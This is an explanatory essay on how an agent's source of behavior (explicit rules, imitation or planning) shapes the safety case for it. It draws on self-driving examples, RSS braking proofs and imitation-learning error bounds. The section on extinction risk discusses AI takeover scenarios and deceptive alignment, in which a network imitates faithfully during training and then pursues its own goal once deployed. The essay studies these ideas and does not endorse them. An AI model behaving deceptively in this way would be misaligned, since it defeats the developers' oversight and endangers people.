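# Rules, imitation or planning: how the way an agent gets its behavior limits the case for its safety

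## Three ways to obtain behavior, and what a safety argument needs

An autonomous agent is a system that repeatedly takes in observations and selects an action. Examples include a robot arm, a self-driving car and a program that operates other software. The agent's *policy* is the mapping from what it observes to what it does. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes this as π(a | h, g), the probability that the policy π selects action a, given the history h of observations and actions so far and the task g. This definition applies however the policy was produced. A programmer may have written it, a training procedure may have fitted it to recordings of people, or a search procedure may compute each action as the agent runs. The origin matters to anyone who must judge whether the agent is safe, because it determines what they can examine besides the behavior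 itself.

In *The Model-based Approach to Autonomous Behavior*, Hector Geffner (2010) calls the three approaches programming-based, learning-based and model-based. A programming-based agent runs a solution that a programmer worked out beforehand. A learning-based agent runs a controller that an algorithm learned from the agent's own experience or a teacher's. A model-based agent runs a controller that a program derived from a description of the agent's actions, sensors and goals.

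*Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) contrasts the two automatic approaches as learners and solvers. A learner trains for a long time on related problems and then answers at once, while a solver needs no training but computes each answer from a model when the problem arrives. On Atari video games, a learner called DQN and a planner called IW(1) did about equally well, but DQN needed a great deal of training, whereas IW(1) needed none and, in one version, took half a second over each move.

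For questions of safety, the three approaches become explicit rules, imitation and planning. With *explicit rules*, people write down conditions and the actions they require or forbid, and the machine follows them as written. *Imitation* trains a policy to do what human demonstrators did in the recorded situations. It is only part of what Geffner means by learning, which also includes reinforcement learning. There, an agent improves by trial and error against a reward, with no demonstrator whose conduct people already trust. In behavior cloning, the standard form of imitation, the training procedure adjusts the policy's parameters to maximize the sum of log π(a | h, g) over all recorded actions. This makes the demonstrators' choices as probable as possible, but the sum has no term for what happened after an action.

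Planning needs two further objects. A *world model* predicts what will follow from each possible action. A *specification* states which outcomes the agent must bring about or avoid, separately from the actions that lead to them. In classical planning, the simplest case, the world model is a function f(a, s) that gives the state resulting from action a in state s, and the specification is a set of goal states. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the known starting state to a goal state. A specification can also restrict how the agent gets there. In one of Geffner's examples, an agent that uses a tool must eventually return it. Where the world is less predictable, a planner can use model predictive control, which means looking a limited number of steps ahead, executing only the first action, observing the result and planning again.

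Geffner and Bonet, in *A Concise Introduction to Models and Methods for Automated Planning*, apply all three approaches to one small game. An agent must fetch gold from a four-by-four grid while avoiding pits and a monster. It cannot see any of these, but it senses a breeze next to a pit, a stench next to the monster and a brightness in the cell that holds the gold. A programmer can write the controller, an algorithm can learn it in a simulator, or a planner can derive it from a model with seven variables and about 35 million states. All three approaches might produce the same cautious play, stepping only into cells that the clues show to be safe, in which case a spectator could not tell the controllers apart. A reviewer who could inspect them would find a readable rule in the first, a set of trained numbers in the second, and a description of the game and its goal in the third.

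### A closed lane and a red light

A small delivery vehicle drives along a city street. Just before a junction, cones close its lane. The traffic light is red, and a worker beside the cones waves the vehicle through.

Robotaxis already face situations like this. In November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, announced two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The recalls affected all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, some of which had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). An earlier video described by Futurism shows a Waymo car juddering to a halt in front of a construction worker who was giving hand signals and pointing a stop sign at it. In *Waymo Is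 Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what should happen if the person waving a car through a red light is not a police officer.

A rule-based vehicle would match the scene against the conditions in its rules. One rule requires a stop at a red light, and another may let a person with authority over traffic override the signal. The outcome depends on whether the rule writers gave road workers that authority, and on which rule takes precedence. If no rule fits the scene, the vehicle falls back on a default, probably to stay where it is.

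An imitating vehicle's network turns camera images into the action that the recorded human drivers would most probably have taken. Some of those drivers followed a worker's wave, far more stopped at a red light, and training blended both habits into the same parameters. The vehicle has no list of rules to consult, so no line of code states that the wave outranks the light.

A planning vehicle would use its world model to evaluate several actions, such as waiting, creeping forward or crossing. For each action, the model predicts where the crossing cars will be and whether the worker will step into the gap, and the planner compares those predictions with the specification. If the specification forbids only collisions, the vehicle may cross as soon as the model predicts a clear junction, regardless of who is waving. If it also forbids passing a red light without authorization, the worker's status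 matters again, and the model has to represent it.

### The method is not the software

All three vehicles would probably use a trained neural network to recognize the worker, the cones and the light, so it would be a mistake to equate rules with conventional code, imitation with neural networks, or planning with formal logic.

A planner can use a neural network as its model. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a planner for robots. Given a candidate sequence of actions, the model predicts the future as a point in the same numerical space into which a pretrained network maps the written task. The planner executes the candidate whose predicted future lies closest to the task description. In simulation, it solved 87% of 288 tasks with instructions and scenes it had not encountered before. Ten vision-language-action models, which are policies that map images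 and instructions directly to movements, averaged 22% after the researchers fine-tuned them for the comparison. Nearly everything in the system comes from training, but it is still a planner because it chooses actions by searching over predicted results. However, its specification is a sentence plus a learned measure of similarity, which is much harder to check than a set of goal states.

Training on demonstrations does not necessarily make a system an imitator either. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, start from a set of successfully executed plans, which is the kind of data an imitator would learn from. They use it to build a *conservative model*, which may reject safe actions but never accepts an unsafe one, and give that model to an ordinary planner. Under the paper's assumptions, any plan the planner finds will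 reach the goal, but it sometimes finds no plan where one exists. Conversely, Geffner points out that AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, can count as an imitator whose teacher is a planner.

Learned policies complicate matters further because some of them plan internally. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot undo a bad push. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a trained network represented its own future moves up to about 50 steps ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports similar plans in another Sokoban agent and confirms, by intervening on them, that they influence what the agent does. Neither agent had a built-in planner. More generally, *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any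 agent that performs well enough across a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and gives an algorithm that recovers an approximation of that model from the policy.

Even if capable policies contain world models, the distinction still matters for a safety argument in a narrower form. A world model is *explicit* when people can inspect and query it apart from the policy. Li and colleagues can use their model to predict the result of a movement the robot will never make. With the Sokoban networks, researchers had to find the plans by probing after training, and they did so in a single game. The recovery theorem yields an approximate model whose error shrinks only as the agent becomes more capable or masters more complex goals. Both results are useful evidence about a policy, but neither gives a reviewer a separate model and specification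 against which to check each proposed action in advance.

Most working robots are *hybrids*, meaning that their behavior comes from two or more of the three methods. Designs range from structured pipelines built around models to single networks trained end to end, and Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that combining the two approaches is often valuable in practice.

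### What a safety case contains

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before developers of advanced AI took an interest in them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence, such as test results, establishes facts that people can rely on. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

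Suppose the developer of the delivery vehicle claims that it is acceptably safe on the streets of one city. This claim is too broad to check directly, so the developer breaks it into smaller ones, such as that the vehicle passes a red light only when an authorized person directs it to and no crossing traffic is in the way. Tests at ten thousand simulated junctions might support that smaller claim, but only if the simulated workers directing traffic gesture roughly as real ones do, and the safety argument has to include a reason to believe that they do.

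Lee and colleagues sort evidence into seven overlapping families. For comparing rules, imitation and planning, five kinds matter most:

- *Inspection and tracing to requirements*: by reading the system's parts and linking each to the requirement it serves, reviewers can establish that an identifiable part addresses every hazard on their list.
- *Proof*: a mathematical derivation can establish that a property holds in every case a stated model covers.
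- *Comparison with a trusted demonstrator*: side-by-side records can establish that the agent acts as an accepted driver or operator does, in situations like those in the records.
- *Statistical testing*: repeated trials can establish, with a stated confidence, that the failure rate lies below some bound under conditions like those of the trials.
- *Monitoring in use*: records from deployment can establish how often failures occur in practice and whether the assumptions behind the other evidence still hold.

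Traditional safety cases in aerospace, rail and nuclear power relied on inspection, proof and test coverage. Lee and colleagues explain that this worked because engineers designed to precise specifications, the same inputs produced the same outputs, and the argument largely stood until the next design change. Those conditions don't hold for a system that acquires its behavior in training, since developers discover much of what it can do only afterwards. Safety arguments then shift toward statistics and comparison with an existing human or automated system. That baseline has often never been formally certified, so a new system can be no worse than the old one and still not be safe.

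### Operating domain and novelty

All of this evidence holds only under some conditions. The *operating domain* is the set of conditions for which a safety case claims to hold, such as roads, speeds and weather. If the delivery vehicle's domain excludes road works, the closed lane is outside it, and the developer must explain how the vehicle will detect the cones and what it will do next. If the domain includes road works, the developer must provide evidence of how the vehicle responds to workers who wave.

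Waymo's record shows how much this boundary can matter. According to company figures relayed in CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*, its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025, with 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than an average human driver would have had over the same distance in the same cities. That is a lot of statistical evidence, but most of it comes from surface streets, so it supports little about freeways. Waymo had allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that California's regulator barred them from the state's freeways in November 2026 after incidents in construction zones, and that the company then suspended freeway driving nationwide, which limited its cars to the roads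 where the evidence was strongest.

An earlier recall shows that monitoring may find such a boundary only after repeated events. Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* gives a timeline from the report that Waymo filed with the US road safety agency in June 2026. It lists one construction-zone event on April 11 and five more under April 19, after which Waymo restricted freeway driving and told cars to avoid construction zones that were on the map. The entry for May 18 adds seven events. Waymo stopped freeway driving the next day and decided on the recall in June, after 13 events in all. Koopman thinks the first event should have triggered an investigation. The map-based restriction also couldn't keep cars out of construction zones that nobody had mapped yet.

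A situation is *novel* when the rule writers did not foresee it, the demonstrations did not cover it or the world model does not represent it. A novel situation can still be inside the operating domain. The waving worker, for example, can be novel even in a domain that includes road works. The worker can also be novel for one vehicle and not for another. Rule writers may have thought of road workers with authority over traffic, while the recordings used to train an imitating vehicle contain none. A planner's world model may accurately represent the worker as a moving obstacle one and a half meters from the curb but have no variable for what a raised arm means.

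## The case for explicit rules: behavior that can be read and proved

Defenders of explicit rules favor them because people can read a rule, trace it to the danger it guards against and tell when the machine has broken it. In some cases, people can also prove that obeying the rule prevents harm. Defenders accept that a rule about road workers, for example, exists only if somebody thought to write it.

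### From hazard to rule

This way of working comes from flight control, nuclear shutdown systems and other machinery whose failure can kill. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the steps. Engineers list the hazards, which are circumstances that carry an unacceptable risk of harm. They write requirements, which state what the system must bring about in the world to remove or reduce each hazard, and then specifications, which state how its parts must behave to meet the requirements. Programmers write code to the specifications. Reviewers check each step against the one before it, and confirm that any code not called for by a requirement is harmless.

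One hazard for the delivery vehicle is hitting crossing traffic, which leads to the requirement that it pass a red light only if an authorized person directs it to and the junction is clear. The specification would define "authorized" and "clear" in terms of what the sensors report, and lines of code would test for both. If the vehicle stayed at the light while a worker waved it through, an investigator could find out why by looking up the definition of "authorized".

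Rules of this kind already run a good deal of infrastructure. *A formal specification of the desired software behaviour* (2025), written for a Dutch canal lock, sets each requirement in plain words beside its logical formula. One requirement is that when the operator orders the barrier to stop, it will stop and all four of its traffic lights will turn red. A lock keeper can judge from the plain words whether that is the right rule, and engineers can check the software against the formula. *Verification of Configurable SRA Systems* (2026) describes applications designed by signaling engineers at RFI, which manages Italy's rail network. The applications' generated code ran to between 11,000 and 14,000 lines, and verification experts proved safety properties of them. One proof took a computer 18 seconds, after people had strengthened the property by hand so that every step of the program would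 preserve it.

### A following distance with a proof

Roads are harder than locks and railways because the engineers don't control the other drivers. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed driving rules for these conditions, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three researchers, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, wanted a safety argument that did not depend on billions of test miles, and an explanation whenever a self-driving car killed someone.

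RSS interprets the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their acts could harm others. It begins with five informal rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take the right of way when others haven't given it, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) explains the formal versions of these rules. Each pairs a condition, which the car can check from current measurements, with a *proper response*, a way of driving that avoids a collision if the car starts it while the condition holds.

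The rule against hitting someone from behind shows how this works. A follower drives at speed v behind a lead car at speed u. In the worst case, the lead car brakes as hard as it can, at a rate B. The follower takes a time ρ to react and may still be accelerating at up to a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, which is less than B.

During the response time, the follower covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ. It needs a further (v + aρ)²/2b to stop. The lead car stops in u²/2B. Because the lead car brakes harder, the gap keeps shrinking once the two speeds are equal, so it is shortest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. The minimum safe gap is therefore

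d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B,

or zero if this comes out negative.

Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the response time is half a second. The other values come from an example that Hasuo quotes: acceleration of 2 m/s², guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² for the follower and maximum braking of 8 m/s² for the lead car. The follower travels 10.25 m before it brakes and 55.1 m while braking from 21 m/s. The lead car stops in 25 m, so the follower must keep a gap of about 40 m.

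The gap is *dangerous* when it is shorter than d. The follower must then start braking within ρ, at b or harder, and keep braking at that rate or harder until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. Once stopped, it must not set off until the gap is safe.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a follower which obeys this rule never hits the car ahead. They divide the whole journey into stretches that each begin with a safe gap, and show that no stretch contains a collision. The first stretch begins when the follower sets off, before it can have hit anything. If the gap stays safe throughout a stretch, there is no collision, because the gap would have to become dangerous before it could shrink to zero. If the gap does become dangerous, the follower begins its response with a gap of d, which is just long enough for the response to prevent a collision. The response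 ends either with a safe gap, which begins the next stretch, or with the follower at a standstill, where it waits until the gap is safe.

A proof covers every combination of speeds and gaps that its assumptions admit, far more than anyone could test. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used a computer to check a proof for a rule about following another car. The proof relies on the fact that the following car's possible stopping point never lies beyond the lead car's. The result holds for every controller that stays within the rule's limits, so a manufacturer can change how the car drives inside those limits without proving the rule again.

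Violations are also easy to identify. An investigator with a log of positions and speeds can calculate when the gap became dangerous and whether the follower responded in time. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still sorts driving situations into safe and dangerous. Hasuo adds that a proved rule can remain in use for decades, so a shared collection of rules would only grow.

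### When a premise is false

Now suppose the road is wet and the follower can brake at only 2.5 m/s², with everything else unchanged. It needs 88.2 m to stop from 21 m/s, so the safe gap rises from about 40 m to about 73 m. If the follower still assumes 4 m/s² and keeps a gap of 40 m, it will hit the stationary lead car at about 13 m/s, or 46 km/h. The proof is still valid, but it assumes a braking rate of 4 m/s², which the follower can't reach on this road.

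*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists many ways this can happen. On a downhill road, gravity works against the brakes and the tires press less firmly on the surface. In a tight curve, the tires use some of their grip to turn the car. Brakes overheat and wear out, while better tires may let the lead car stop harder than assumed. The lead car may brake on a cleared track in the snow while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice. Sensor errors add uncertainty, since a run of bad readings can always mislead the car.

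A car that allowed for the worst case everywhere would keep a longer gap than most people would want. Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap needed between two cars travelling at 25 m/s. If the follower can brake at 0.6 to 1 g (1 g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s²) and the lead car at 0.7 to 1 g, about 40 m is enough. If the follower is on ice and the lead car can brake at more than 1 g, the gap has to be 727 m.

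They also found collisions that the original formula misses. The formula compares only where the cars stop, which is enough only when the follower has the weaker brakes. A follower with stronger brakes can hit the lead car while both are still moving, even if its calculated stopping point is behind the lead car's. If the two braking rates in the 20 m/s example are swapped, the formula allows a gap of zero, but the cars need nearly 2 m. The original proof assumed that the follower had the weaker brakes, so the mistake would be using the formula without that assumption. Koopman and colleagues added a term to cover the case.

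One reply to the wider criticism is that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already written that regulators should set the parameters, that the values could differ on wet or icy roads, and that they trade safety against usefulness. For example, a following car that assumed the lead car could stop instantly would be safe however hard the lead car braked, but it would have to treat all moving traffic as if it were standing still.

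IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards, has tried to settle such assumptions for the industry through its working group on the behavioral safety of automated driving. The group's 2022 standard sets minimum assumptions about what other road users may reasonably be expected to do in a set of scenarios, but it leaves out errors in perception and prediction and doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

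Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operating domain into many small domains, such as flat dry road or steep icy road, and proving a following distance for each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right domain. Strauss and Mitsch use their model to derive monitors, which compare the model with the car's measured motion and detect when the proof no longer applies.

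These replies make false premises easier to find than they are in a system whose premises nobody has written down. But detecting weak brakes during an emergency stop is too late. The car would have to test its brakes beforehand, as Koopman and colleagues propose, and the road could still change between the test and the emergency.

### Gaps, conflicts and misfires

In the braking example, the right rule fires with a wrong number in it. In a novel situation, the rules themselves may be wrong.

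Sometimes no rule applies. For example, if the rule writers thought only of police officers, the delivery vehicle has no rule for a road worker's wave. Hasuo points out that a complete safety proof would need rules to cover every moment of every journey, and that people have to derive and prove each rule for a particular driving scenario, of which there are a huge number.

A rule can also leave a gap when it becomes impossible to obey. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) translates "do not hit someone from behind" into a logic of obligations and finds that a car cannot meet the obligation once a collision is unavoidable. The paper proposes cancelling the obligation at that point, which makes the logic consistent, but the rule then provides no basis for choosing a gentle collision over a violent one.

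At other times two rules conflict. The rule for following other cars avoids this by design. Each nearby car sets an upper limit on the follower's acceleration, and the follower can satisfy all the limits by obeying the lowest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that this would no longer work if a car also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, because it could then have to accelerate and brake at once. The delivery vehicle faces this kind of conflict, since the light requires it to stop and the worker requires it to go.

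The third kind of failure is a misfire, in which a rule's conditions are met but following it doesn't serve its purpose. The red light is there to protect crossing traffic, but the rule makes the vehicle wait even if the workers have closed the crossing road. A rule to obey anyone in a high-visibility jacket could misfire more dangerously, if the worker were waving to a colleague and the vehicle took the wave as a signal to go.

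Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for self-driving software, compared their rules with human judgments and found that one rule misfired when several pedestrians walked close to a car. The rule, which was about keeping clear of people, favored a sudden evasive maneuver, but most human judges wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had approached it. RSS has similar problems. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, show that it permits a car to facilitate an accident, and *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that it can misplace responsibility when a car helps other road users by departing from the proper response.

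Chang and colleagues also tested a simple rule-based driver against one trained by reinforcement learning, using software that searched simulated traffic for violations. In common scenes without pedestrians or cyclists, the rule-based driver broke at least one rule in 77% of samples, and the trained driver in 97%. In scenes rebuilt from real collision reports, the rule-based driver broke a rule in 98% to 99% of samples and the trained driver in 93% to 97%, and the rule-based driver's violations were worse on average. The rule-based driver's advantage did not carry over to these rare and dangerous scenes, though it only followed a preset path, and better rules might have done better.

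### Priorities, safe stops and smaller domains

When rules conflict, the usual remedy is to rank them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that the self-driving company nuTonomy used. In a *rulebook*, each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it. The rule for a speed limit might measure how long the car was speeding. The rule against hitting people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so slowing down reduces the violation even when the car cannot avoid a collision. Some rules outrank others, but not every pair has to be ranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranking rule that x violates less.

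Suppose the delivery vehicle's rules, from highest to lowest priority, are to avoid collisions, obey people with authority over traffic, stop at red lights and make progress. If the junction is clear, waiting and crossing satisfy the first rule equally. Waiting violates the second rule and crossing violates only the third, so the vehicle crosses. If the designers swap those two rules, it waits. If they leave the two unranked, the rulebook ranks neither action above the other.

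The ranking settles the conflict only if the vehicle correctly identifies who has authority. It doesn't prevent gaps or misfires. If the designers forgot to include road workers among those with authority, waiting doesn't violate the second rule, and the vehicle stays at the light. If the vehicle mistakes a passer-by in an orange jacket for a worker, it crosses on red.

A rulebook is also a specification that ranks outcomes without giving the actions that reach them, so nuTonomy's cars used a planner to find those actions. The planner has to predict what others will do. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, notes that earlier rulebooks could evaluate an outcome only after everyone had moved. The newer version estimates the risk of violating each rule and counts only the part above a tolerated threshold. Without that threshold,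 the vehicle would never cross the junction, because crossing nearly always carries slightly more risk of collision than waiting, and all of that risk would count against the top rule.

Someone also has to choose the ranking. Chang and colleagues collected 19 driving rules, which allow more than 10³⁵ possible orders, and made the problem manageable by ranking groups of rules. Their standard ranking agreed with human preferences between pairs of trajectories about 81% of the time, nearly as often as individual judges agreed with the overall human preference (about 84%). Agreement rose to about 86% when they chose a separate ranking for each scenario, which suggests that no single order is right everywhere. For example, a car with weak brakes should give more weight to keeping its distance. But designers can write special rankings only for situations they have foreseen.

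For everything else, the usual default is to stop. This works at first for the delivery vehicle, which is already stationary at the light. But if it stays there, it may block the only way past the road works, and impatient drivers may pull out around it into traffic they can't see. If it loses sight of the worker after it has begun to cross, stopping leaves it in the path of crossing cars. On ice, it may not be able to stop. Koopman and colleagues imagine a car that slides to the bottom of an icy valley and is hit by the car ahead, which slid up the far side and then back down.

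Pulling over may be safer than stopping in the road, but it takes several maneuvers, each with its own conditions. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that the original RSS rules are not enough to get a car to a chosen place on the shoulder. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an extension that splits the maneuver into simpler parts and derives rules for each.

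The vehicle must also check that it is safe to move. Bloomfield and Rushby recall an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a Cruise self-driving car, which then dragged the victim several yards. A default rule to clear the road after a collision could cause the same injury if its writers had not considered that someone might be under the car. Defaults therefore need their own hazard analysis. *Safe-ROS* (2025), which traces a robot's safety requirements to verified code, acknowledges that a full safety argument must still define safe states and recovery procedures.

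Developers can also narrow the operating domain. If they excluded road works, they would not need to write rules for workers who direct traffic by hand, but the system would still have to handle cones that appear overnight.

Limiting speed is more promising. Koopman and colleagues suggest that early vehicles might stay below 20 km/h in many conditions, because they could stop quickly and would be less likely to kill a pedestrian. A false premise also does less harm at low speed. With both cars at 20 km/h and the other values unchanged, the RSS gap is about 6.5 m if the follower brakes at 4 m/s² and 9.7 m if it brakes at 2.5 m/s². Wrongly assuming the stronger braking leaves the follower about 3 m too close, compared with 33 m at 72 km/h. A slow delivery vehicle can tolerate much larger errors in its rules about distance, but driving slowly won't help it decide whether to obey the worker.

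## The case for imitation: safety borrowed from the demonstrator

Human drivers cope with road workers, ambulances and loose dogs without a written rule for each, and defenders of imitation want machines to learn that competence from them. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that in many domains it is easy to demonstrate good behavior and hard to define a reward for it. The safety argument is that if people very rarely cause some kind of harm, a machine that behaves almost exactly as they do will also very rarely cause it.

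### From likeness to a bound on harm

Let B be a harmful event, such as driving into crossing traffic at a red light. Let p be the probability that B happens on a trip with a human demonstrator at the wheel, and q the probability that it happens on the same trip with the imitator at the wheel. Finally, let δ be the largest difference that the change of driver makes to the probability of any event. Then

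q ≤ p + δ.

The same reasoning applies to language models, which learn by imitating text and whose actions are words or word fragments. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give an inequality for any score between 0 and 1 assigned to a whole sequence of actions. The imitator's average score is lower than the demonstrator's by at most a measure of the distance between imitator and demonstrator. Scoring each sequence 1 if it doesn't contain B and 0 if it does gives a bound on q.

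Imitation can keep an agent away from a hazard that people avoid, even if nobody has thought of that hazard or knows why people avoid it. This is an advantage over rules, which protect only against hazards that somebody listed.

However, the bound is useful only when δ is very small. Suppose people cause a collision (B) on one trip in a million. If δ is also one in a million, the imitator causes a collision on at most two trips in a million. Even if δ is only one in a thousand, the bound allows the imitator to cause about a thousand times as many collisions as people do.

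A developer who relies on this argument needs evidence for several premises. The people in the recordings must rarely cause B in the vehicle's operating domain. If some of them roll through red lights at night, the imitator will learn to do so too. The likeness must hold over whole trips that the imitator drives itself, not only for single decisions on the recordings. The imitator also needs the information that the people had. A driver may hear the road worker shout, while a camera records only the wave. Finally, the argument covers only imitation. Developers often train an imitator further for reward, and *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual penalty for straying from the imitator does not reliably keep the result close to it.

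### Extinction as a test case

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this reasoning to the risk that a very capable system trained only to imitate people might take control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A system that did both would be easy to tell from a person, but training pushes the system toward being indistinguishable from one. Anyone who expects a catastrophe therefore has to explain in detail how the training would fail. Cohen and Hutter don't extend this argument to artificial agents that plan over the long term, which they consider dangerous.

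They answer six such explanations. One comes from *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019). People plan, so a flexible model trained on their decisions should learn something like planning, but probably not exactly the human procedure. In Krueger's example, a person plans over a limited period, or wants only a limited amount of something, and a model learns the same planning without the limit. Such a model might seek power as a means to its ends. Krueger was quite unsure how much this mattered, and allowed that mistakes in imitation might be harmless.

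Cohen and Hutter reply that the model has to fit all of its training data, which are full of people whose planning has limits. Even someone who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from someone who would take over the world to get it right. In the delivery vehicle's recordings, drivers wait behind the cones for five minutes when they could have squeezed past the worker. A model that assumed they cared only about punctuality would predict those decisions wrongly, and training would correct it. Cohen and Hutter think a model would be unlikely to treat people as unlimited planners only in situations where both kinds of planning may always have led to the same recorded action, because that is a more complicated account of the data. Their reply is convincing for a model that has finished learning from varied data. It is weaker for a neural network partway through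 training, which might learn to plan before it learns the limits of human planning.

Another explanation is *deceptive alignment*. Cohen and Hutter adapt it from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, whose own examples concern reinforcement learning. A network might develop a component with a goal of its own. If that component worked out that it was in training, and that training would alter it if it behaved badly, it could imitate people faithfully until developers deployed the network and then pursue its goal.

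Cohen and Hutter doubt that training would produce such a component, or preserve it. The component would need to represent its outputs as affecting its own parameters and, later, the outside world. An imitator must know a great deal about the world to predict people, but it does not need to represent any effect of its own beyond the current calculation. To imitate well during training, the network must also contain something that works out what a person would do. The deceptive component then only adds permission to output that answer. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training updates should gradually remove the component. Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument is not conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built, and is harder to make if, for instance, the two calculations share parameters.

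A simpler objection is that history contains no evidence of what people would do if they could take control of humanity, because nobody has been able to. A commenter raised this in a 2024 forum discussion of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, agreeing with the title but finding the argument weak. The commenter would have been surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted to take $10 trillion without broad consent, assuming they could get it and spend it. On this view, imitators are safe mainly because they will lack the power to do much harm, which is a poor thing to rely on in the long run. Another participant replied that extra wealth matters less to people the more they have, that people usually gain power gradually, and that a good imitator would share both traits.

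The objection is about p, which has to be the probability that people would cause the catastrophe *in the imitator's position*. As long as an imitator has roughly human abilities, it copies human inability along with human restraint. Cohen and Hutter themselves point out that someone writing a story about an AI that conquers the world doesn't know how to conquer the world, so a faithful imitation of that writer won't produce a plan that works. But developers could run an imitator a thousand times faster than a person thinks, or run a million copies together, and no person has ever been in that position. The argument then depends on the claim that few people would accept human extinction. That claim is plausible, but it is a judgment about motives with no track record to support it, and it doesn't rule out tyranny.

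### How one mistake leads to another

A developer can easily measure how often the policy disagrees with the drivers in the recorded situations. It is much harder to show that δ is small, because on a real trip the policy's earlier actions affect which situations it meets next. Suppose the delivery vehicle drifts 30 cm toward the curb. If no recorded driver was ever that close to the curb, the policy has no example of how to steer back, so its next action is more likely to be wrong and the drift may grow. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

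*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates Ross and Bagnell's earlier bound on the damage that imitation errors can do. Suppose a run consists of T decisions, a bad step adds at most 1 to the loss, and the policy errs with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator meets. Then imitation adds at most T²ε to the expected loss of a run, because the policy leaves the demonstrator's path in at most a fraction Tε of runs and each departure can spoil at most T steps. With 1,000 decisions and an error rate of 0.0001, up to a tenth of runs leave the path and each may go wrong for up to 1,000 steps, giving up to 100 expected bad steps per run. In some problems the loss does grow with the square of T, so no better bound holds for every case.

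Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The developer trains a policy on the demonstrations, lets it act, and records the situations it gets into. The demonstrator then says what they would have done in each one. The developer adds these answers to the data, trains the policy again and repeats, so that the data come to include situations the policy reaches by mistake and how the demonstrator would recover from them. In tests on two video games, a kart race and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods. The demonstrator for Super Mario Bros. was a planning algorithm.

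With DAgger, the expected number of added bad steps is roughly uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. For the same 1,000 decisions (T) and error rate of 0.0001 (ε), this is 0.1 × u. If the demonstrator can always recover after five bad steps, the expected number is 0.5 instead of 100. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u is 1,000 and the expected number is 100 again.

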